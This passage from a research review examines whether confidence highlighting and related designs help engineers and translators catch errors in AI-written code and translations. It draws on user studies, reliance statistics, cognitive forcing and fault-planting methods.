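| Minutes per program | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Survival of marked tokens | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Survival of unmarked tokens | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
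| Rated usefulness of the marks (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Probability marks had no measurable benefit, and participants largely ignored them. They kept the marked tokens 73.9% of the time, and kept the same tokens 76.8% of the time when the marks were not shown. "It was noise, so I completely ignored it," said one participant. The engineers in the 2021 interviews might also have come to ignore TransCoder's marks if they had worked with them for longer.

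People changed many more of the tokens that the edit model marked, partly because those tokens needed changing. They left 53.5% of the same tokens unchanged without marks and 35.3% with marks, so the marks led people to change about 18 more of every 100.

Participants finished about a minute sooner with edit-model marks than with probability marks, a statistically significant difference. They also finished 40 seconds sooner with edit-model marks than with no marks, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.066). The ten-minute limit probably hides part of the benefit, because participants who ran out of time were recorded as taking ten minutes. This happened on 70% of the programs with no marks or with probability marks, compared with 44% of the programs with edit-model marks.

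The differences in tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145), so the experiment does not establish that even near-ideal marks lead to more correct code. The gap between 38.3% and 50.0% would matter if it were real, but a study of 30 people can easily miss an effect of that size. Experience with Python made a larger difference. People with more than five years passed 51.5% of the tests on average, and the four with less than a year passed 8.3%.

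Participants rated the edit-model marks just below neutral. Several complained that a mark showed where to look but not whether to delete the token, add something to it or rewrite the whole line. A better score for choosing which tokens to mark would not solve that problem.

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training a general edit model on coding tools' records of how developers change the tools' suggestions. They acknowledge that the idea has a serious weakness, because such a model can learn only from errors that people correct. If most engineers skim past `high = size`, the line will look correct in the records, and the tool will not highlight it. The highlights would then be least reliable on the errors that reviewers already accept too often.

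The records may also be less useful than their volume suggests. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (2025) used more than 24 million interactions between developers and a coding tool to rescale a model's confidence scores by Platt scaling. On average, this did not make the scores more reliable. Fitting the scale to each developer could help, but the benefit depended heavily on how much data that developer had produced. An edit model might still work, because it would learn a new score instead of rescaling an old one.

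### Whether people neglected the unmarked code

People kept 87.1% of unmarked tokens in programs with edit-model marks, compared with 79.3% of all tokens in programs without marks (p < 0.001). The comparison is unfair because the 79.3% includes all the faulty tokens, which people were bound to change, while the 87.1% excludes most of them because the edit model had marked them. The difference by itself therefore does not show over-acceptance, in which people stop checking code that has no colour.

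A fairer comparison would follow the same unmarked tokens in both conditions. The paper doesn't give that figure, but its other figures allow an estimate. With edit-model marks, 75.3% of all tokens survived. If s is the share of tokens that were marked, then

s × 35.3 + (1 − s) × 87.1 = 75.3,

which makes s about 23%. Without marks, those tokens survived 53.5% of the time and all tokens together survived 79.3% of the time. If u is the survival rate of the remaining tokens, then

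0.23 × 53.5 + 0.77 × u = 79.3,

which makes u about 87%. The tokens that the edit model left unmarked therefore survived about 87% of the time whether or not the other tokens had marks. The same calculation for probability marks gives about 80% without marks, compared with the 80.9% observed with them.

These estimates are approximate because the published rates are rounded averages and slightly different numbers of people worked on each program in each condition. The uneven numbers matter because most of the edit-model marks were in the Ruby-like program. If the true share of marked tokens were anywhere from 20% to 25%, the estimate for u would be between about 86% and 88%, which is close enough to 87.1% to remove the apparent sign of neglect.

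The survival rate of unmarked tokens is not enough to show that people checked the unmarked code as carefully as before, because most of those tokens were right and should have been left alone. Suppose one unmarked token in 100 was wrong, and half the participants would have fixed it without highlighting but none fixed it with highlighting. The survival rate would rise by only half a percentage point, too little for such a rough estimate to detect. Survival rates can show that people did not rewrite less of the unmarked code overall, but detecting over-acceptance requires counting how many unmarked errors people left in place.

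### An error that no mark could show

The base 7 program had one error that highlighting could not mark, because the code needed to handle one kind of input was missing. If a participant deleted the extra 0, the program would pass every unit test but still fail on that kind of input.

| | No marks | Probability marks | Edit-model marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who missed the case | 2 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
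| Their average time before submitting, in minutes | 7.53 | 9.05 | 6.84 |

People who missed the case submitted soonest when they had edit-model marks. They may have deleted the marked 0, seen the tests pass and stopped checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise the possibility of over-reliance but call the evidence inconclusive, and the groups were too small to support a firmer conclusion. If one fewer person had missed the case with edit-model marks, the miss rate would have been 22%, close to the 18% without marks.

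The counts are also biased, because a participant still struggling with the extra 0 when time ran out could not submit a program that passed the tests but failed on the missing case. If edit-model marks helped more people get past the 0, more people could then make this mistake. A better measure would be the share who missed the case among those who passed the tests.

The interviews are more worrying than these counts. Several participants said they had taken the absence of a mark as a sign that the code was correct. One, discussing how many tokens a tool should mark, said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." This is reliance on unmarked lines in Meyer's sense, although nobody measured how far these participants acted on it.

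A shorter completion time is ambiguous for the same reason. Vasconcelos and colleagues count it as a benefit, but people who skim the unmarked code also finish sooner.

### Marks that come with alternatives

In *HILDE*, a newer experiment, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) treat extra time as a good sign. They built a coding assistant that marks some tokens in red. A programmer who selects a marked token sees the model's alternatives, each with a short explanation of what it would change. If the programmer chooses an alternative, the assistant rewrites the code that follows.

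The researchers first tried highlighting tokens based only on the model's uncertainty. This overwhelmed people in early trials because so many highlights fell on harmless choices. It also failed to highlight some popular functions that were unsuitable for the task. So the researchers had a second language model judge how much each alternative would affect the program, and they gave more weight to tokens whose alternatives mattered. The finished assistant highlighted only a few places in each piece of code.

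Eighteen people, 16 of them students, each wrote two short programs with this assistant and two with an ordinary one based on the same model. The researchers picked tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code, but did not tell participants to focus on security. With the marks and alternatives, participants' code had 31% fewer vulnerabilities on average (2.67 versus 3.89). Participants also took 76 seconds to accept a suggestion instead of 36, and spent about two minutes longer on each task, although the difference in task time was just short of statistical significance.

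This is the best evidence so far that marks can lead people to accept fewer errors in code, but the marks were only part of the treatment. Every program that participants wrote for the password task with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely, because that assistant suggested only one weak method. The new assistant's menus offered stronger methods, so even a programmer who knew nothing about the subject could pick one. A red mark alone would not have made that possible. With the new assistant, 91% of deliberate security repairs came from choosing an alternative. An experiment with a third group that saw the marks without the menus would show how much the marks contributed.

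The menus could also leave a fault only partly repaired. In one task, a program had to open files only inside a safe folder. Participants with the new assistant often chose an alternative that blocked one way out of the folder, but none of them blocked a second way, which uses a link that looks like an ordinary file. The only person who blocked both was using the ordinary assistant and had looked up the documentation. Someone who has just improved a marked line has some reason to think the problem is solved, so a partial repair may be harder to notice than an untouched error.

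Participants were about equally confident in their solutions with both assistants (4.4 and 4.5 out of 5), even though the code differed. The paper also states that people trusted AI-written code more after using the new assistant, but the average it gives is lower for the new assistant (3.39) than for the ordinary one (3.72).

### No trial yet on translated code

No published experiment appears to have given engineers translated code with a confidence mark on each doubtful line and then counted the errors they accepted. The engineers who saw TransCoder's marks in 2021 did not have to accept or reject anything. The 2022 experiment at IBM compared people who had a translation with people who did not, so it did not test the effect of marks.

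The closest work is a tool by Wu and colleagues that marks suspect lines in translated code. It relies on differences in behaviour instead of confidence, and no group of engineers worked both with and without its marks. Before building it, the researchers gave five developers the faulty translation that mishandles the `#` characters. None repaired it within 30 minutes, and they spent an average of 17 minutes understanding the code. All five agreed that marks on the likely errors would help a great deal. They had not seen any marks, so their answers show that they wanted such a tool but not whether it would help them.

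Wu and colleagues ran a comparison with a language model in place of the engineer. When GPT-3.5 received the suspect lines along with the source and the translation, it repaired 43% of the faulty programs in one attempt, 59% more than when it received only the source and the translation. Much of the gain came from the model attempting repairs more often, because it often classified faulty translations as correct when the suspect lines weren't identified. Nobody has shown that people respond the same way.

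### Professional translators and marked text

Translators who edit machine translations of ordinary language work much like engineers reviewing translated code. Both compare a machine's output with its source and correct the errors. But translators can't run a sentence to test it, and a sentence usually has more acceptable translations than a line of code does, so many of their edits are matters of style.

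In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professionals correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social-media posts, 12 working from English into Italian and 12 into Dutch. All 24 worked on the same documents, about 6,800 English words, but they were split into four groups of six, each with a different display. The first group saw no marks. The second saw consensus marks, which covered whatever at least two of three other translators had changed, much like the edit-model marks on code. The third saw marks from xCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had labelled. The fourth saw uncertainty marks, which came from the translation model itself.

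To mark uncertain words, the researchers ran the model ten times with random parts of it switched off and measured how much each word's probability varied. They chose this method because plain word probabilities did poorly in a preliminary comparison, scoring about 0.1 at picking out the words that translators had changed, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The chosen method scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, better than xCOMET but below a single human translator, who scored over 0.5.

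None of the marks consistently made translators faster. The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as a missing "not", a wrong acronym or two swapped numbers, to see whether the marks helped translators catch them.

| | No marks | Consensus marks | xCOMET's marks | Uncertainty marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that were marked | – | 65% | 62% | 100% |
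| Planted errors that translators fixed | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

Translators who had marks of any kind fixed 16 to 19 percentage points more of the planted errors than those who had none. Professionals can easily miss errors that look plausible, such as swapped numbers, which are similar to a fee of 25 copied as 20. One of the six translators without marks fixed the swapped numbers, compared with four of the six who had xCOMET's marks.

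Marking every planted error brought no further gain, and translators with uncertainty marks still left 40% of the errors uncorrected. False marks may be the reason, since these translators left at least three-quarters of the marked text unchanged.

Some planted errors had no xCOMET mark, so the study can also show what happened to errors that a tool missed. Grouping the 13 errors by where xCOMET marked them gives these averages:

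| xCOMET's marks | Fixed by translators without marks | Fixed by translators with xCOMET's marks |
|---|---|---|
| In both languages (6 errors) | 61% | 78% |
| In one language only (4 errors) | 21% | 52% |
| In neither language (3 errors) | 39% | 36% |

The gain came from errors that xCOMET had marked in at least one language, and translators with marks fixed about as many of the unmarked errors as translators without them. That is mildly reassuring, but the last row rests on only three errors, and the results differed between them. One was an addition that did not belong in the text. All six translators without marks removed it, but only three of the six with xCOMET's marks did. Translators with marks did slightly better on the other two errors, both wrong acronyms. One of these was in the same sentence as another wrong acronym that was marked in Italian, so a mark may sometimes lead people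 to a neighbouring error.

Translators' edits to unmarked text differed between the two languages. With xCOMET's marks, the Dutch group changed 8% of the unmarked text in social-media posts, while Dutch translators without marks changed 17% of the same text, as one would expect if people neglected unmarked text. The Italian group with marks changed more of the unmarked text than Italian translators without them, 18% compared with 6%. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may explain the contrast, but each group had only three translators. One of the three Dutch translators without marks changed 32% of the social-media text, and the other two changed 7% and 18%, so a single heavy editor could have produced much of the difference.

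Making fewer edits is harmful only if the skipped edits were needed. In a sample that other professionals checked, the Dutch translators who saw xCOMET's marks left an average of 134 errors, at least as many as the machine translation had before editing, while those who saw no marks left 101. Most of the extra errors concerned style rather than accuracy, and the Dutch group that saw uncertainty marks left only 84, so the marks themselves are not an obvious cause.

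Most translators thought the marks had neither influenced them nor helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the results for the planted errors suggest they were wrong. Some had noticed that the tool missed errors and sensibly responded by "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence".

### A smaller follow-up with every error marked

van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, gave eight English-to-Dutch translators eight texts of about 200 words, two with each of four displays. One display had no marks and another had xCOMET's. In the remaining two, a language model corrected the translation, and the tool marked every place where its version differed, either with or without showing the correction.

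Neither speed nor overall quality differed significantly between the displays, but the marks helped translators fix many more of the two errors planted in each text. Translators fixed 62.5% of these errors (20 of 32) without marks, 90.6% (29 of 32) with either kind of mark alone, and 84.4% (27 of 32) when the tool also suggested corrections. These counts are calculated from the percentages, given eight translators with four planted errors each per display. The counts printed in the paper are different and do not fit its percentages. The small drop with suggestions could easily be due to chance.

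Translators' impressions were again unreliable. Five of the eight said that marks made no difference to the errors they spotted. Six believed the suggestions had made them faster, but the timings showed no average gain.

The study cannot show whether marks lead people to overlook unmarked errors, because every planted error had a mark. xCOMET had found only 11 of the 16 errors and the other language model only ten, so the researchers marked the rest by hand. The results still give an idea of how much neglect of unmarked errors would cancel the benefit of the marks. If xCOMET's marks had covered only the 11 errors it found, and translators had fixed 90.6% of those and none of the other five, they would have fixed 62.3% overall, almost exactly what they managed without marks. This assumes that the 11 errors were no easier to fix than the other five.

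If a tool marked only two errors in ten, as one based on token probability might, a much smaller drop in the share of unmarked errors caught would cancel the benefit of the marks. A reviewer who caught 62.5% of errors without marks, and then fixed 90.6% of the marked ones, would still have to catch at least 55% of the unmarked ones to do as well as before.

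## Designs that keep reviewers checking

A tool that marks only a few errors can still be useful if reviewers keep reading the unmarked lines. Designers can encourage this in several ways, most of which slow reviewers down or annoy them. Few experiments have tested these methods on translated code, so much of the evidence comes from people answering medical questions, comparing cars or planning meals.

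### How many lines to mark

Marking more lines covers more errors, so reviewers accept less faulty code. It also produces more false marks, which take time to check and can lead reviewers to rewrite correct code. A sensible limit is the number of marks the reviewer has time to check, since someone with time for 20 checks gains little from 105 unranked marks. In a payment routine where every line is worth checking, marks are useful only for deciding what to read first.

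A short list can miss most of the errors. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe a tool at Meta called Spotlight, which picks out the few parts of a change that most need a person's attention. They tested it on 208 AI-written changes in which human reviewers had found a problem. One of Spotlight's top five marks landed on a known defect in only 9.8% of those changes. (Spotlight used Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.)

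### Shading, percentages and green lines

Shading shows only that one line is more doubtful than another. An exact percentage could reduce both misuse and disuse by helping a reviewer decide whether a line is worth checking, but only if the score is calibrated and the reviewer knows the threshold. In ordinary code, a half-minute check is worthwhile once the chance of error reaches 0.7%, so a line labelled "99% confident" is worth checking even though it looks safe, because it has a 1% chance of error.

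Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a label of high or low confidence, some saw "85%" or "30%", and others saw sources or nothing extra. Across the displays that expressed confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount, so the stated confidence influenced people about as much as the content did.

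People initially trusted the chatbot slightly less when they saw percentages than when they saw labels, but the difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. They only rated a screenshot, so the experiment can't show which format leads to better checking. In eight earlier interviews, some people thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right. One assumed high confidence meant the AI had already "double-checked", so she would not need to.

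More detailed marks don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw each word shaded by its generation probability agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, against 67.4% for people who saw no marks. People who saw a percentage for each step of the model's reasoning opened links to outside sources on 31.8% of questions, against 55.7% without marks. Neither group was more accurate than the people who saw no marks. Each display used a different scoring method, so the format may not explain the whole difference. An engineer's outside source is the Java, and a display that seems thorough enough to replace it could do harm.

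Marking safe lines green is meant to prevent needless rechecking. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, a 2023 experiment with 120 people, tested red and green marks on numbers that GPT-3 gave about pairs of cars. On the one comparison where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without marks, 53% with red marks only, and 58% with red and green marks. Many of the people who saw red marks asked the model again.

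The gain from adding green is too small to mean much in groups of about 40. The researchers also made the error appear in red, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a wrong number is green. At their cut-off of 50%, the faulty `high = size`, which had a probability of 0.90, would be green. Marking only the doubtful lines is safer, especially if the display includes a note that nobody has checked the rest.

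### Reasons and alternatives

Attaching a reason to a mark can help a reviewer find the error or dismiss a false mark quickly. Participants in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted this kind of guidance. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers acted more often on AI comments attached to particular lines, although acting on a comment doesn't show that it was right.

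A reason can make a wrong line more convincing, much as Dzindolet's explanations increased reliance even when it was unwarranted. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. A reviewer can check "The Java has `size - 1` here" in seconds. "This is the usual upper limit for a binary search" sounds helpful, but the reviewer has to work through the loop to check it.

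Omissions in an AI's reasoning are particularly hard to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people missed an omission and still trusted or agreed with the reasoning in 35% to 42% of cases. For contradictions and invented facts, the figure was 9% to 14%. A reason given for `high = size` that doesn't mention the loop condition would have this kind of omission.

Showing alternative translations can reduce over-acceptance by putting the right code in front of the reviewer. It can also reduce over-rejection, because a menu offering `mid` and `middle` shows that only the name was uncertain. Engineers at IBM found errors by comparing alternatives. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes someone who noticed that ChatGPT gave two different years for Tesla's first car, checked the facts and reached the right answer. So disagreement between versions can prompt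 a check, but reading several versions takes time, as it did for the engineers who received five translations.

Alternatives also help only where the tool offers them. The model's second choice after `high = size` was the minus sign that would have led to the right code, but a tool that opens menus only at low-probability tokens would not show it. In *hmCodeTrans* (2024), the engineer instead corrects part of a translation, and the model uses the correction to retranslate other parts. This reduced editing effort in tests that included five engineers. However, the new translation may replace lines the engineer has already checked, so the tool should show which lines changed.

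### Tests that compare the source and the target

A comparison test runs the source and the target on the same input and reports any difference. Because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence, it can catch errors on unmarked lines, which reviewers are most likely to over-accept. Hassnain found 160 defects in published Rust translations this way. A matching result also gives a reviewer some reason not to rewrite code that merely looks odd. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues gave running the code themselves a higher priority for AI-written changes than for human-written ones.

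The choice of test inputs matters more than their number. The Python `find` fails if the target is larger than everything on the list. If a program picks four account numbers and a target at random from the same range, the target is the largest about one time in five, and 20 tests would miss the fault about 1% of the time. With 1,000 account numbers, the target is the largest about once in 1,001 tests, so even 1,000 tests would miss the fault 37% of the time. If every target comes from the list, the tests will never find the fault. A tester who tries an empty list, a target below the smallest number and a target above the largest will find it at once.

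Engineers may not think of those cases. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) reports that engineers using coding agents mostly considered the "happy path", where everything goes as expected. A tool could generate the edge cases, but somebody still has to keep the old system running and decide which results to compare, including files and database changes.

A display could also mark the lines that no comparison test has run. The mark would have a clear meaning, but an unmarked line could still be wrong. The faulty third line, for example, would be unmarked because every test of `find` runs it.

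### Asking for a judgement before showing the marks

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions on 199 people, who had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three times in four. In one version people had to click to see the AI's suggestion, in another they answered before seeing it and could then change their answer, and in the third they waited 30 seconds to see it. The comparison groups immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, and some also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

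| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions but did not improve their overall results. By a rough calculation from these figures, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its answer appeared at once and about 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore probably reduced over-acceptance but increased over-rejection. Adding the AI's stated confidence made no significant difference.

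People tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they used designs they liked less and trusted less, so developers may resist forcing. In a company trial described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers mostly preferred seeing the AI's review at the start to requesting it when they wanted it.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports a better result from 214 people doing AI-assisted writing. Asking them to question the assumptions in the AI's plan reduced over-reliance without making the task more demanding, although they preferred a different version.

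Asking reviewers to click "approve" is unlikely to keep them checking. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. A better prompt for `find` would ask the engineer to read the Java and write down the starting values of `low` and `high` before the Python appears.

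Adding friction to the review of every function would take too long. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding it only where a mistaken acceptance would be serious, and warns that it can backfire if managers keep an impossible deadline. Reviewers may then spend less time on the cases that need the most thought.

### Planting known faults

A company can measure reviewers' attention by planting faults and counting how many they catch. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If some faults are on marked lines and others on unmarked ones, the company can see whether reviewers are neglecting the unmarked code. Knowing that any function may contain a planted fault could also keep reviewers from assuming that the code is correct.

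Planted faults have to be realistic. For an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in twelve small programs. One was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. They avoided very obvious faults, such as ones that crash the program.

Planted faults can also be used to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults and six real ones, there were probably about ten real faults, of which four are still in the code. This assumes that both kinds are equally hard to find. With only 20 planted faults, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

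Reviewers spend time on faults planted to test them, and may resent the test if nobody told them about it. They may also reject more correct code, because the planted faults make errors more common. The company must keep the copy with planted faults separate from the code it releases.

### What developers asked for

Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues at the software company JetBrains and Lund University designed a review tool with professional developers (*Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, 2026). In a first workshop, 17 developers listed the difficulties of reviewing AI-written changes to several files, and trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous" problems. Seven of the developers returned to sketch solutions, which the researchers turned into a prototype.

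The prototype shows a risk for each line and each file. In the developers' sketch, a line that people have rarely changed is riskier to change than one they change often. The researchers' broader definition also considers how important the line is to the program's logic, performance or security. Confidence is how sure the model was of what it wrote, so a line can be high-risk even if the model was certain and right. A reviewer deciding whether a check is worthwhile can use risk per line mainly to help estimate the loss from an error, and a calibrated confidence score to help estimate how likely an error is.

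Change history is harder to use for a translation because every target line is new. A tool would have to take the history from the matching source line. Even that history is only a rough guide, since a vital calculation and a trivial log message may both have gone unchanged for ten years.

The prototype also has an AI "judge", a language model that examines the change and shows red, yellow or green lights. Heander and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can be wrong too, and recommend presenting its verdicts as probabilities. Its green lights could still encourage reviewers to skip code.

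In the follow-up survey, 43 people watched an animated demonstration of the tool. The researchers had discarded another 54 responses as AI-generated. Of the respondents, 67% agreed that the tool would help them assess whether AI-written changes were trustworthy, and 52% expected this to take less effort than with their current tools. About a third had taken part in the workshops, so they were rating ideas that they or their colleagues had helped develop. Nobody reviewed any code with the prototype, so the survey is evidence that developers want such a tool, but not that it would calibrate their reliance. Researchers could test its effect on reliance by planting errors in code marked with green lights and counting how many of the errors reviewers catch.

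### Whether to steer reviewers' attention

Maddila and colleagues argue that reviewers cannot check AI-written code line by line at scale, so tools must direct them to the parts that matter most. They point out that agents often change several files in one session, which makes each change larger.

Suppose a reviewer has time to compare 500 lines of a 10,000-line translation with the source, and finds 60% of the errors in the lines they read. If they choose lines at random, they would catch 3% of all the errors. If a tool marks 500 lines that contain 20% of the errors, and they read those instead, they would catch 12%. They lose nothing by skipping the other 9,500 lines, because they didn't have time to read them anyway.

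Confidence highlighting may lead reviewers to skip code they would otherwise have read. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume that unhighlighted text has been checked. Tufano and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared professional developers who started their reviews with GPT-4's comments to those who started with none. Developers with the comments concentrated on the places GPT-4 had pointed out, and saved no time. The comments covered 42% of the planted faults on average, yet the median review found 50% of the faults with or without them.

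If those developers kept 89% of the AI's correct findings, the share they kept of all its comments, they found only about 22% of the faults it missed. This estimate mixes averages with medians, and the faults the AI missed may also have been harder for people to find. It is still the best indication that, in programs short enough to read in full, steering reviewers can make them miss as many errors as it helps them catch. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own.

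Meta's system makes skipping unmarked code part of the process. If Spotlight marks nothing and the change appears to match what the developer asked for, the author can approve and merge it before any colleague reviews it. In the test on 208 changes with known problems, Spotlight raised no concern about 42%. Meta has attributed no defects to self-reviewed changes, but has reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Only 78 authors a week were completing self-reviews by late spring 2026, so the difference may come from a few cases. Even so, one would expect fewer reverts among changes selected for looking safe.

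Steering is therefore easiest to justify when reviewers could not read most of the code. Reviewers can read all of a short translation, or one that handles payments, and marks that draw them away from the unmarked code may do more harm than good. In the 10,000-line example, the reviewer still misses 88% of the errors, so a company that relies on steering also needs comparison tests or smaller changes.

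### One function under two displays

Suppose an engineer reviews the Python `find` after it has passed tests on 8 and 10. One display colours `size` in `high = size`. The engineer compares the line with the Java and sees that `- 1` is missing, but remembers that some binary searches start this way. The next line shows that this one should not, because `high` must be a valid index in a loop that runs while `low <= high`. The engineer restores the `- 1`, tries 30 and gets -1, as in the Java.

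The other display colours only `mid`, because the model also gave some probability to `middle`. The name is harmless and the formula matches the Java, so the engineer dismisses the mark in seconds. The engineer can still find the fault by continuing to compare the two versions, but it will be released if they assume the uncoloured lines are safe and approve the function.

Suppose that 80 of 100 engineers catch the fault when the mark is on `size`, 50 when there are no marks, and 30 when the mark is on `mid`. Over many faulty functions like this one, the marks would help only if they fell on the fault more than 40% of the time. If the tool hid the marks until engineers had submitted their own comments, about 50 would already have reported the fault before they saw the mark on `mid`, and it would give them no reason to withdraw the report. A comparison test with a target above the largest account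 number would expose the fault whether the tool showed the marks immediately or hid them at first.
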